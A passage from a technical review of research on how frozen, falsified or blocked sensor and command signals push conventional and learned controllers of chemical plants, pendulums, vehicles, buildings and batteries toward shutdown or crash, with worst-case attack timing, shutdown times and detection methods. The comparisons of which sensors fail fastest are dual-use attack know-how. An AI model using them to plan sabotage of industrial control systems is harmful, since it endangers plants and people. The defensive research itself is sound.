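| Reactor pressure | 8.6 hours | no shutdown |
| Separator outflow | 12.0 hours | 11.6 hours |
| Feed of gas A | 22.2 hours | no shutdown |

Freezing the purge flow or the separator temperature never caused a shutdown. The 22-hour figure is an average of only five runs, because the plant stayed within its limits in the other 45. The main feed already contains a large share of gas A, so the plant can often compensate for an error in the separate feed.

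No attacker could reliably achieve these worst-case times, because nobody knows during a run whether the current peak will be the highest. Krotofil and colleagues also tested several rules for choosing when to attack in real time, and these mostly led to slower shutdowns.

Without the feed disturbance, the readings stayed close to their setpoints, and the plant was harder to shut down. Freezing the reading for gas A no longer caused a shutdown at any value. For the recycle flow, the separator level and the stripper outflow, the time to shutdown more than doubled. But steady operation didn't protect every loop, and a second failure could undo much of its benefit. Freezing the separator's outflow reading in steady operation made the separator's liquid level swing. When the level reading then froze at a low point of the swing, the plant shut down after 3.4 hours, compared with about 12 hours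 for a single frozen sensor. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment with two readings, the first fault caused the transient that made the second one harmful.

In a companion study, *Timing of Cyber-Physical Attacks on Process Control Systems*, Krotofil, Cardenas and Angrishi (2014) also blocked signals at random times. These runs are the better guide to accidental failures, such as a broken cable, because such failures aren't timed to coincide with a peak. With a random start, the reactor level reading had to stay frozen for at least seven hours to cause a shutdown in 75% of runs, compared with about two hours in the worst case. Freezing the pressure reading at a random time did not reliably cause a shutdown.

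For the worst case, the companion study froze each reading at the most extreme value from 20 runs. Freezing the reactor temperature reading at its highest value caused a shutdown in 22 minutes. The reading varied only between 122.86 and 123 °C across those runs, so the frozen value was at most about a tenth of a degree from normal at first. No check for implausible values would have caught it. Most of the damage must have come afterward, as the controller kept correcting an error that could not shrink because the reading was frozen.

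### The time left for operators

A shutdown becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. In the earlier example of a reading that freezes four minutes after a setpoint change, the temperature crosses the limit 4.8 minutes after the freeze. The correct reading has to return within 2.7 minutes to prevent this, because the temperature keeps rising for a while after the controller starts to cut the heat. The Tennessee Eastman studies report times to shutdown, so operators would have less time to intervene than those figures suggest.

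Operators first have to notice the problem. Krotofil and colleagues explain that many field devices send a new value only when it has changed significantly. If the plant is steady, a working sensor may therefore be silent for as long as a broken one. In tests at the Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere, some control systems went on using stale data indefinitely. The most common finding was that a sensor never appeared as offline if its connection stayed open, even when it sent no data. A controller would expose many such failures if it recorded the age of each value and required a regular signal even when nothing had changed.

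Cárdenas and colleagues used a model of the plant to detect false sensor readings. The model predicts each reading from the controller's commands, and an alarm sounds when the accumulated difference between prediction and reading becomes too large. When they halved the pressure reading, the alarm sounded after about 42 minutes, more than 12 hours before the pressure would have reached its limit. The controller then used the model's prediction instead of the reading, and the reactor stayed safe.

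Because the reactor responds slowly, Cárdenas and colleagues had hours to spare and could set the alarm thresholds high enough to avoid false alarms. They also tested false readings designed to stay below the thresholds. A sudden large error did little damage because it had to shrink to avoid an alarm before the reactor had responded much. Errors that grew gradually were more effective, but the reactor still stayed within safe limits at the chosen thresholds.

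In the full plant, falsified readings from the reactor temperature sensor can lead to a shutdown in 39 minutes or less, so an alarm after 42 minutes would come too late. A faster alarm needs lower thresholds, which produce more false alarms. In the slow reactor, these had little effect. Cárdenas and colleagues lowered the thresholds tenfold and ran 1,000 simulations without any attack. Even after false alarms had switched the controller to the model's predictions, the pressure never rose above 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in runs without alarms.

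A setpoint change is a hard case for this method. The model is linear and is described as accurate when the plant is reasonably close to its steady state. During a large transient, its predictions are less reliable just when the error in a stale reading grows fastest. Predictions are also a poor long-term substitute for readings in a plant that is unstable without control.

In *Gather or Act?*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) studied how to find the cause of an alarm, using simulated equipment faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. If all the readings from one part of the plant stop changing, either the network link or the module that digitises the signals may have failed. The controller keeps using the old values in both cases, so the plant behaves the same way. In the simulation, repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module takes about an hour. Tracing the link takes two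 minutes and identifies the right cause 97% of the time.

With a shutdown 39 minutes away, even the right repair would finish too late, but switching to a backup channel takes only about a minute. The backup in this simulation delivers readings 36 seconds late. That dead time is small for a plant with hours of margin but more serious for a fast loop.

Most faults did not call for urgent action. Mohammadi Ruzbahani compared possible responses at thousands of decision points by simulating the outcome of each. In a test set with a more natural mix of faults, the choice of response changed the probability of a shutdown in only 116 of 784 decisions. In a second set, which had more of the dangerous faults and often no backup, it did so in 391 of 1,200. When the cause was ambiguous and there was no backup, gathering more evidence was the best first step in about a third of decisions, taking into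 account that the defender did not know the cause. These results concern accidental faults, and an intruder who also falsified the diagnostic evidence could make tracing the cause less reliable.

A larger margin would give operators more time but costs money. Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an earlier analysis in which keeping the reactor at least 100 kPa below its shutdown pressure raised costs by 5%. In the full plant, a low pressure reading raises the reactor pressure from about 2,800 to 3,000 kPa in roughly eight hours. If the pressure rises steadily, each 100 kPa of margin therefore gives operators about four hours. For a fault that causes a shutdown in 20 minutes, the same margin might give them only ten minutes.

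### What depends on the plant and what on the controller

Krotofil and colleagues warn that their shutdown times apply only to the control scheme they used. In *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) show how much shutdown times can differ between schemes. They simulated the Tennessee Eastman plant under two conventional control schemes, the one by Larsson and colleagues that Krotofil and colleagues had used and another by Luyben and colleagues. They forced one sensor at a time to the value 127, regardless of what it measured. The table shows the minutes until shutdown for the six sensors that both schemes use.

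| Sensor forced to 127 | Larsson's scheme | Luyben's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 6 | 26 |
| Reactor pressure | 498 | 9 |
| Reactor level | 26 | 62 |
| Separator temperature | 26 | 149 |
| Separator level | 34 | 19 |
| Stripper level | 128 | 10 |

Both schemes were tested with the same plant, false values and shutdown limits. With a false pressure reading, the plant ran for more than eight hours under Larsson's scheme and for nine minutes under Luyben's. With a false reactor temperature reading, it took more than four times as long to shut down under Luyben's scheme as under Larsson's. Neither scheme was safer for every sensor, and the sensors that most need protection differ between the two.

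Krotofil and Cárdenas mention that the pressure loop in the scheme they used acts through a very small purge valve, which probably explains why the size of the pressure error hardly affected the time to shutdown. A reading slightly below normal caused a shutdown after about 8 hours, and a reading of 127 kPa, about 2,700 kPa too low, took 8.3 hours. If a slight error is enough to close the valve eventually, a larger one can't do much more. The size of the error mattered much more for the separator outflow sensor. They found that forcing its reading to the end of its range reduced the time to shutdown from about 7 hours to 8 minutes.

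Large errors can also make the plant's initial state less important. For the four sensors whose falsified readings shut the plant down fastest under Luyben's scheme, Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues measured the same shutdown times with and without the feed disturbance that Krotofil and colleagues had used. The disturbance matters far more when a reading is frozen, because it determines both the value at which the reading freezes and how far the true value then moves.

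Under any controller, tank volumes and valve sizes determine how quickly the worst possible commands can shut the plant down. A false temperature reading shut it down in six minutes under Larsson's scheme, so the plant's inertia can't guarantee more time than that under any other controller that can issue the same commands. Any extra time has to come from the controller or from a protective system around it. The figures of 8 and 22 hours therefore can't be relied on for a learned controller on the same plant.

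None of these controllers was learned. The transients came from feed disturbances and other false readings, not setpoint changes, so the setpoint example has only theoretical support here. The mechanisms should also apply to learned controllers, but their relative importance may differ.

Integral action can make a frozen reading more dangerous. Suppose the small tank has a safety margin of 10 degrees and its reading freezes 0.1 degrees below the setpoint. A policy with a slope of 5 and no memory holds its command constant, and the water settles 0.5 degrees too warm. The controller with integral action from the earlier example also adds 0.05 to its command every second, so the water passes the safety limit in just under five minutes. A learned policy without memory could therefore be much less vulnerable to a frozen reading in a self-regulating plant. It loses this advantage in an unstable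 plant, where even the correct constant command doesn't keep the plant steady.

Learned policies may be less resilient than conventional controllers because of their structure. Cárdenas and colleagues attribute part of the reactor's resilience to its division into separate loops, none of which reads every sensor or controls every valve. In Huang and colleagues' test with the production reading at zero, this division let the pressure controller limit the damage. A single neural network often reads all the sensors and sets all the valves. It could learn to use the true readings to discount a false one, or one false reading could make it move every valve in the wrong direction. Experiments with conventional controllers can't show which is more likely. Tests that interfere with learned controllers at chosen times give more direct evidence.

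## Attack experiments on learned controllers of physical systems

The most detailed timing experiment on learned controllers, in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), simulates an attacker who blocks commands to the actuator but leaves the sensor readings correct. The actuator then keeps applying the last command it received. If a policy has no memory, freezing all its sensor readings would have much the same effect, because it would keep issuing the same command. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about stale readings, but weaker evidence about readings that an attacker shifts by a chosen amount.

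### Three plants that fall over

The plants are a pendulum balanced upright, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. A time step lasts 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 seconds for the other two. A run ends in a crash when an angle or position passes a fixed limit.

Haroon and colleagues tested four controllers on each plant. One was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional controller with fixed slopes calculated from a linear model. It updated its command at every step. The other three were trained by reinforcement learning to choose both a command and how long to hold it, up to eight steps. They differed in how strongly their training rewarded long holds. A backup LQR controller took over if a short forecast showed the plant leaving the safe range.

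The attacker was also a learned policy, trained to cause a crash with little blocking. It crashed all four controllers on all three plants in every test run. The table shows how many seconds of blocking it used on average.

| Controller | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| learned, weak preference for long holds | 1.06 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| learned, medium preference | 1.12 | 0.32 | 1.24 |
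| learned, strong preference | 1.13 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

On the cart-pole, the learned controllers failed after much less blocking than LQR did, although the one with the medium preference also fell in 31% of runs without any attack. On the pendulum, the type of controller made almost no difference. The quadrotor results were mixed, and two of them varied widely between training seeds. Learned controllers were therefore not consistently easier to crash than the conventional one.

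### The smallest number of blocked steps

Haroon and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the number of blocked steps that can cause a crash. Let x be the plant's displacement from its resting point, and measure its size with

$$V(x) = x^{\top} P x,$$

where P is a fixed matrix of weights. V is a squared distance. Call its value at the start V₀, and its smallest value on the edge of the safe region V_crit.

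Suppose the actuator holds the neutral command while the attacker blocks it. The plant then moves by itself, and a linear model multiplies x by a matrix Φ at each step. G₁ is the largest factor by which one such step can stretch the distance:

$$G_1 = \max_{x\neq 0}\sqrt{\frac{V(\Phi x)}{V(x)}}.$$

After N blocked steps, the distance has grown by a factor of at most G₁ᴺ, and V by at most the square of that. A crash requires V to reach V_crit, so

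$$V_0\,G_1^{2N} \ge V_{\text{crit}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G_1}.$$

The unstable plant from the section on inertia provides a simple check of the formula. Its deviation grows by a factor of 1.01005 per second and must grow 20-fold to go from 0.5 to the limit of 10. The formula gives log(400)/(2 × 0.01), or about 300 seconds, which matches the earlier table. The formula is exact for one variable, but for several it assumes that the displacement lies in the direction of greatest growth at every step, which may not be possible for two steps in a row. G₁ can exceed 1 in a stable plant because of the temporary growth described earlier.

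The table gives the formula's results for the three plants. The last column gives the shortest single block, starting immediately, that crashed the LQR controller in at least 95 of 100 runs.

| Plant | G₁ | log(V_crit/V₀) | Formula | Rounded up | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.22 | 3.29 | 8.3 | 9 | 30 |
| Cart-pole | 1.23 | 1.02 | 2.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 1.26 | 2.21 | 4.8 | 5 | more than 80 |

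On the quadrotor, 80 blocked steps crashed 91% of runs, and the researchers did not test more. The measured values all exceed the calculated limit, by a factor of 3.3 for the pendulum, 10 for the cart-pole and at least 16 for the quadrotor. Some gap is expected, because the formula describes the worst direction of displacement, while the measured value is the point at which nearly every run has crashed. An engineer can calculate the limit before any experiment, but the cart-pole's limit of 0.12 seconds is a poor guide to the 1.2 seconds it lasts.

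The assumption of a neutral command is a more serious problem. If the unstable plant's command is stuck at 8 above neutral, a deviation of 0.5 reaches the limit in 76 seconds, far below the supposed minimum of 300. With its command stuck at 60 above neutral, the small heated tank uses up its margin in 18 seconds, even though its G₁ is 0.99 and, under the theorem, no amount of blocking can cause a crash when G₁ is below 1. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that a different held command adds a bounded shift, but they rely on the gap between the formula and the measurements to cover it. The gap was wide enough in their experiments, but in a process plant the shift could easily be the main danger.

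### When the attacker acts

The controller reduces V between blocks, so for a given number of blocked steps, the theorem's upper bound on V is highest when the steps are consecutive. This applies only to the bound, and an interrupted schedule may do more damage in practice.

Against LQR on the pendulum and the cart-pole, the learned attacker used a single block that started at the first step of every run. To crash 95% of runs, it needed 34 steps on the pendulum and 35 on the cart-pole, compared with 30 on either plant for the simple block in the table.

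Of the three plants under LQR control, only the quadrotor was more vulnerable to a complex blocking schedule than to a single immediate block. The attacker typically let one step pass and then blocked in an average of 1.8 bursts. This schedule took 31 steps to crash 95% of runs, while a single immediate block took more than 80. The researchers argue that timing matters because the quadrotor can crash in three ways: by tilting, drifting sideways or leaving its height range. The held command may also contribute. If the attacker lets one command through, the actuator may hold a strong correction that soon becomes wrong, whereas immediate blocking may leave it near neutral.

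Waiting also helped the attacker against some learned controllers on the cart-pole. In one run, the attacker did nothing for 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted under a controller that often left its command unchanged for long periods. It then blocked commands for 0.32 seconds, and the pole fell. Against this controller, the attacker needed 0.40 seconds of blocking on average, compared with 0.91 seconds for a rule that blocked whenever a one-step forecast showed V rising. Such a controller lets the plant drift between updates, which probably gives an attacker better moments to attack.

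Against two of the learned quadrotor controllers, regular bursts that ignored the plant's state needed 0.60 and 0.64 seconds of blocking, about half as much as the learned attacker. A defender who tests only against a learned attacker could therefore overestimate how long the plant can go without commands. In a test on one learned quadrotor controller, the learned attacker caused a crash in every run, even when it received very noisy measurements or no speeds.

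These results seem to conflict with the Tennessee Eastman simulations, where a blocked signal did most harm when the attacker waited for an extreme reading. But the runs here begin with the plant displaced and the controller bringing it back. An attack at the first step is therefore an attack during a transient. If the attacker waited until the pendulum's deviation had shrunk tenfold, V₀ would be 100 times smaller, and the formula would require about 12 more blocked steps:

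$$\frac{\log 100}{2\log 1.22} = 11.6.$$

In the chemical plant, the readings start close to their setpoints and move away later as the feed changes. An attacker there loses little by waiting, and a value frozen later may be badly wrong. Krotofil and colleagues also blocked less, usually freezing one sensor while the other control loops kept working, whereas here no command gets through.

Both pendulums and chemical plants can be unstable. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) tests a controller that learns during operation on a linear model of the Tennessee Eastman plant, and describes the process as unstable without feedback. The two systems differ more clearly in speed. At the growth factor in the table, a deviation of the pendulum can double in 0.17 seconds, while the fastest shutdown in the earlier Tennessee Eastman results took six minutes.

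### Altered readings on vehicles and a real robot

Fan and colleagues, whose reward and safety results appear in the first section, did falsify readings. They assumed an attacker who knows the controller only from recordings of its normal operation. The table shows the average number of steps with a safety violation in runs of up to 300 steps, under three per-step attack budgets.

| Task | True readings | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.20 |
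|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circular course | 1.1 | 81 | 97 | 125 |
| Car in a corridor | 0.1 | 1.9 | 59 | 257 |
| Drone in a corridor | 0.0 | 8.7 | 66 | 256 |

In the corridor tasks, violations rose much faster than the budget. For the car, doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplied the violations by about 30, and doubling it again multiplied them by 4.4. One would expect this if deviations grew roughly in proportion to the budget but counted as violations only once they exceeded the margin. On the circular course, the smallest budget was already enough to exceed the margin, and larger budgets added comparatively few violations.

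The violation counts don't measure how much of the damage came from accumulated errors. The attack altered every reading, so each violation could come from the newest error, the lingering effects of earlier ones, or both. Errors probably do accumulate in a vehicle's sideways position, which depends on all of its past sideways motion. But the corridor tasks also count speeding as a violation, and speeding can begin after a few wrong commands.

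The experiment on a real robot, a small wheeled vehicle on an indoor track, gives better evidence. The robot's policy received 128 numbers computed from a camera image, plus its forward speed and turning rate. Fan and colleagues changed these numbers inside the computer, by at most 0.1 each, without altering the scene in front of the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, after a median of 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random errors of up to the same size and in all 20 runs without falsification.

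Most exits did not come within the first few steps, which suggests that a single false reading was not enough and that wrong steering had to build up. The robot may also have failed only when it reached a difficult bend. With twice the budget and direct access to the policy, the attack drove the robot off the track in all nine runs, at a median of 35 steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because access to the policy changed too.

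Random errors cancel both over time, as they do in the tank, and across inputs within a single step, so either effect could explain why they were harmless. If all 130 inputs had slopes of the same size, an error aligned with every slope would change the command about 20 times as much as a typical random error within the same error limit. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could apply one aligned pattern throughout one run and reverse its sign at every step in another. If the robot left the track only when the pattern stayed constant, the persistence of the error would be the cause.

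In the simulated drone corridor, however, random errors of up to 0.10 caused about 129 violations per run, twice as many as the planned attack. The attack was designed using a model of the plant and an imitation of the policy, and the errors it produced at that limit were evidently poorly chosen. An engineer should therefore run both tests, since neither reliably finds the failures that the other does.

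The defence tests agree with the linear theory about the policy slope. Three policies were trained with a penalty for changing their commands when their readings changed slightly. At a budget of 0.10, the best of these reduced violations from 97 to 0.8 on the circular course and from 66 to zero in the drone corridor. However, these flatter policies had a lower reward on true readings, which fell from 1,137 to 553 in the drone task.

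Training on falsified readings was less dependable. On the circular course, it cut violations under random errors from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the planned attack still caused 65 to 72. In the drone corridor, policies trained this way had 108 to 259 violations under attack, more than the policy without such training. *TCRL* (2026) takes a related approach, training policies against falsifications that depend on one another from step to step. These are closer to the errors of a drifting sensor than independent errors at each step are.

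### What slow storage delays

A vehicle changes speed within a few control steps, but a false reading can take hours to cause harm in a building or battery, because these store heat or charge. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) points out that heat stored in a building delays the effects of control actions in a way that the policy can't observe directly.

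Suppose the thermometer in a cooled building reads 1 °C too high for 12 hours. A good controller brings the reading to the setpoint, so the air is really 1 °C too cold. If the walls follow the air with a time constant of 24 hours, they cool by

$$1 - e^{-12/24} = 0.39\ °\text{C}.$$

Once the thermometer reads correctly again, the air can return to its setpoint within minutes, but the walls take about 17 hours to lose half of their deviation. During that time they absorb heat from the room, which offsets some of the energy that the cooling system wasted. An engineer who monitored only the air temperature would miss this lasting effect.

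*On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) simulated the same error, also for 12 hours, with weather data for a July day in Orlando and a conventional controller. Without falsification, countering the outdoor heat took 1,303.7 kWh between 7 am and 7 pm. Another test replaced the thermometer's signal with a constant 22.005 °C, while the setpoint was 22 °C. The study reports that such falsifications can greatly increase energy use. Even when a frozen reading is only 0.005 °C from the setpoint, integral action can turn the difference into a large deviation, as happened with the small tank.

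Storage also makes early errors matter more than late ones. In a model of room cooling, *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) found that attacking the last step was less useful to an attacker than attacking earlier ones, because there were no later steps in which the temperature could evolve. This result depends on where the calculation stops, since real walls would carry the error into the next day.

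A battery keeps its charge until a command changes it, so it behaves like an integrating plant. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) falsified the readings given to a policy that decided every hour how much to charge or discharge a house battery. With true readings, the house used 0.88 times as much electricity over a simulated year as it did without the controller. False readings changed about 99% of the policy's decisions but raised this ratio only to between 0.91 and 0.93.

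Most of the wrong decisions were close to the right ones, such as charging slightly more than was best. A slight overcharge can make up for an earlier undercharge. When the attack instead steered each decision towards the worst available one, the figure reached 3.27, but this required errors about ten times as large, with temperatures wrong by several degrees. For a battery, the number of wrong commands is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Their direction matters more, as it does for the alternating and constant errors in the heated tank.

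A year's total can't show how many hours pass between a false reading and its effect. A battery that wrongly charges draws extra power at once, but one that wrongly discharges at noon presumably causes no shortage until the evening, when the house would have used the stored energy.

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) falsified readings by 5% in a small simulated grid with learned control. The policy charged a storage unit during peak demand, and one line stayed overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours. The storage gave operators no extra time, because the load on the line depends on how fast the unit charges, which can change immediately even though the amount stored changes slowly.

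Because stored quantities change slowly, defenders can estimate them from past readings. The controller in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) predicts a room's temperature from past sensor data and can use this estimate if the current reading seems faulty. A room's temperature an hour ago is a useful clue to its temperature now, while a pendulum's angle a second ago is of little use for estimating its current angle.

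Broda-Milian and colleagues found that changes between successive readings can also expose falsification. They limited one attack so that its false readings, taken as a set, were statistically indistinguishable from true ones. The attack still raised electricity use by nearly 10% for one type of policy, but the hour-to-hour changes in its readings had a clearly different distribution from normal ones. The test compared the false readings with the true ones over a whole year, so a real detector would have a harder task, particularly if it had to sound an alarm within a few hours.

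### Setpoints outside the training range

A learned policy may react differently to the same 1-degree error at different setpoints, unlike a conventional controller with fixed gains, and its behaviour at setpoints missing from its training can be hard to predict. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this on a simulated reactor without any attack.

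The reactor turns substance A into the desired product B, and then B into an unwanted product C. The controller sets the coolant temperature and the inflow to hold the concentration of B at a setpoint. Bloor and colleagues compared three controllers. The first was a plain neural network that output the commands directly. The second was a fixed PID controller, which has the slope and integral action described earlier and also responds to the error's rate of change. The third combined the two, with a small network that used readings from the plant to continually adjust the settings of a PID controller.

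All three controllers were trained or tuned on setpoints between 0.1 and 0.8 moles per cubic metre, then tested at 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75. The total reward was −2.08 for the plain network, −1.77 for the fixed PID controller and −1.33 for the combination, where values closer to zero are better. The plain network tracked poorly at 0.075, just below its training range. The totals cover all three test setpoints, so they don't show how much reward the plain network lost at 0.075.

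In a test at 0.88, close to the highest concentration the reactor can reach, the fixed PID controller and the combined controller both became unstable, with rewards of −6.81 and −4.04. Hotter coolant produces more B up to about 390 kelvin, but above that temperature the second reaction uses up so much B that further heating lowers the concentration. After further training that included this region, the combined controller learned to respond more gently, remained stable and scored −2.07. Bloor and colleagues report no result for the plain network at this setpoint.

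The deviation equation explains why this matters after a false reading. If the plant's response to the command changes sign but the policy slope does not, the correction becomes a push in the wrong direction. In the small heated tank with a slope of magnitude 5, each second would then multiply a deviation by

$$0.99005 + 0.04975 = 1.0398$$

instead of 0.9403. A deviation of 0.5 degrees would double every 18 seconds and reach 10 degrees after 77 seconds, even though the reading was correct again and the tank is stable by itself.

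A false reading could also carry the reactor from familiar conditions into this region. Suppose the setpoint is 0.8 and the sensor reads 0.15 too low. The reading can reach the setpoint only if the true concentration reaches 0.95, which is presumably more than the reactor can produce. The controller therefore keeps raising the coolant temperature, past the point where heating helps. If the sensor recovers early, the concentration of B reads above the setpoint, and the controller cools the reactor back to normal. If the sensor recovers after the concentration has fallen below 0.8 on the hot side, the controller responds to the correct reading by adding more heat, and the reactor stays hot. Two falsifications of the same size could therefore have very different outcomes because one lasted slightly longer. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the shape of the reactor's response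 and from a controller that still adds heat when the concentration is low, even where heating lowers it further.

The combined controller has another possible weakness. At each step, it adds a correction to its previous command. With fixed settings, the proportional term adds the effect of a single false reading at one step and subtracts it at the next, so the effect cancels out. But the network sets those settings from the last three readings, so the false reading can alter them. If the reading is 10 units too low and the network uses a proportional gain of 10 at that step and 5 at the next, the proportional term adds 100 to the command and then removes only 50. The other 50 remains until the controller corrects it in response to later readings.

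### Timing false readings against setpoint changes

No published experiment appears to have timed false readings relative to setpoint changes in a learned process controller. The attacks on learned vehicle controllers falsify readings at every step, the blocking study uses fast plants with a fixed resting point, and the chemical plant studies that vary the timing use conventional controllers. Bloor and colleagues' reactor would be a convenient place to start, because the code is public and the combined controller trains in about ten minutes on a laptop.

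The experimenter would run each simulation twice with the same measurement noise, once with a false reading and once without, and subtract one path from the other. A run in this reactor lasts 25 minutes and has 120 steps of 12.5 seconds. The setpoint could change from 0.45 to 0.65 halfway through. The false reading would start at each of 40 different steps, some before the change, some during the transient and some after the reactor has settled. It could be too high, too low or frozen, and last for 1, 5 or 20 steps. With three controllers, this makes 1,080 pairs of runs. A second set could change the setpoint from 0.75 to 0.88 to include unfamiliar conditions. The three controllers should first track about equally well on true readings, because otherwise the test would partly measure how well each was tuned.

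For each pair, the experimenter would record the largest deviation, the time until it peaks and the time until it fades. If the reactor's temperature has a safety limit, the experimenter could also measure the latest moment at which restoring the true reading still prevents the temperature from crossing that limit.

If a constant error caused the same deviation at every starting time, any effect of timing on limit crossings would come from the changing margin to the limit. Otherwise, the plant or the policy would be responding nonlinearly. If a frozen reading did as much harm in steady operation as in a transient, the harm would have to have another cause, such as integral action or an unstable loop.

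If the controller has memory, the experimenter could also run the reset test suggested earlier for the Dreamer-type agents. The test restores only the memory in one run and only the reactor in another, to see which of them contains the error.

The experiment should also include a gradual setpoint change, which was enough to keep the temperature from crossing the limit in the 85 °C example. A learned policy trained only on sudden changes might handle a slow ramp worse than a jump, in which case it would need training on ramps too. A single small reactor lacks the long delays and interacting control loops of a full plant, so the natural next test would be the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which has built-in shutdown limits.
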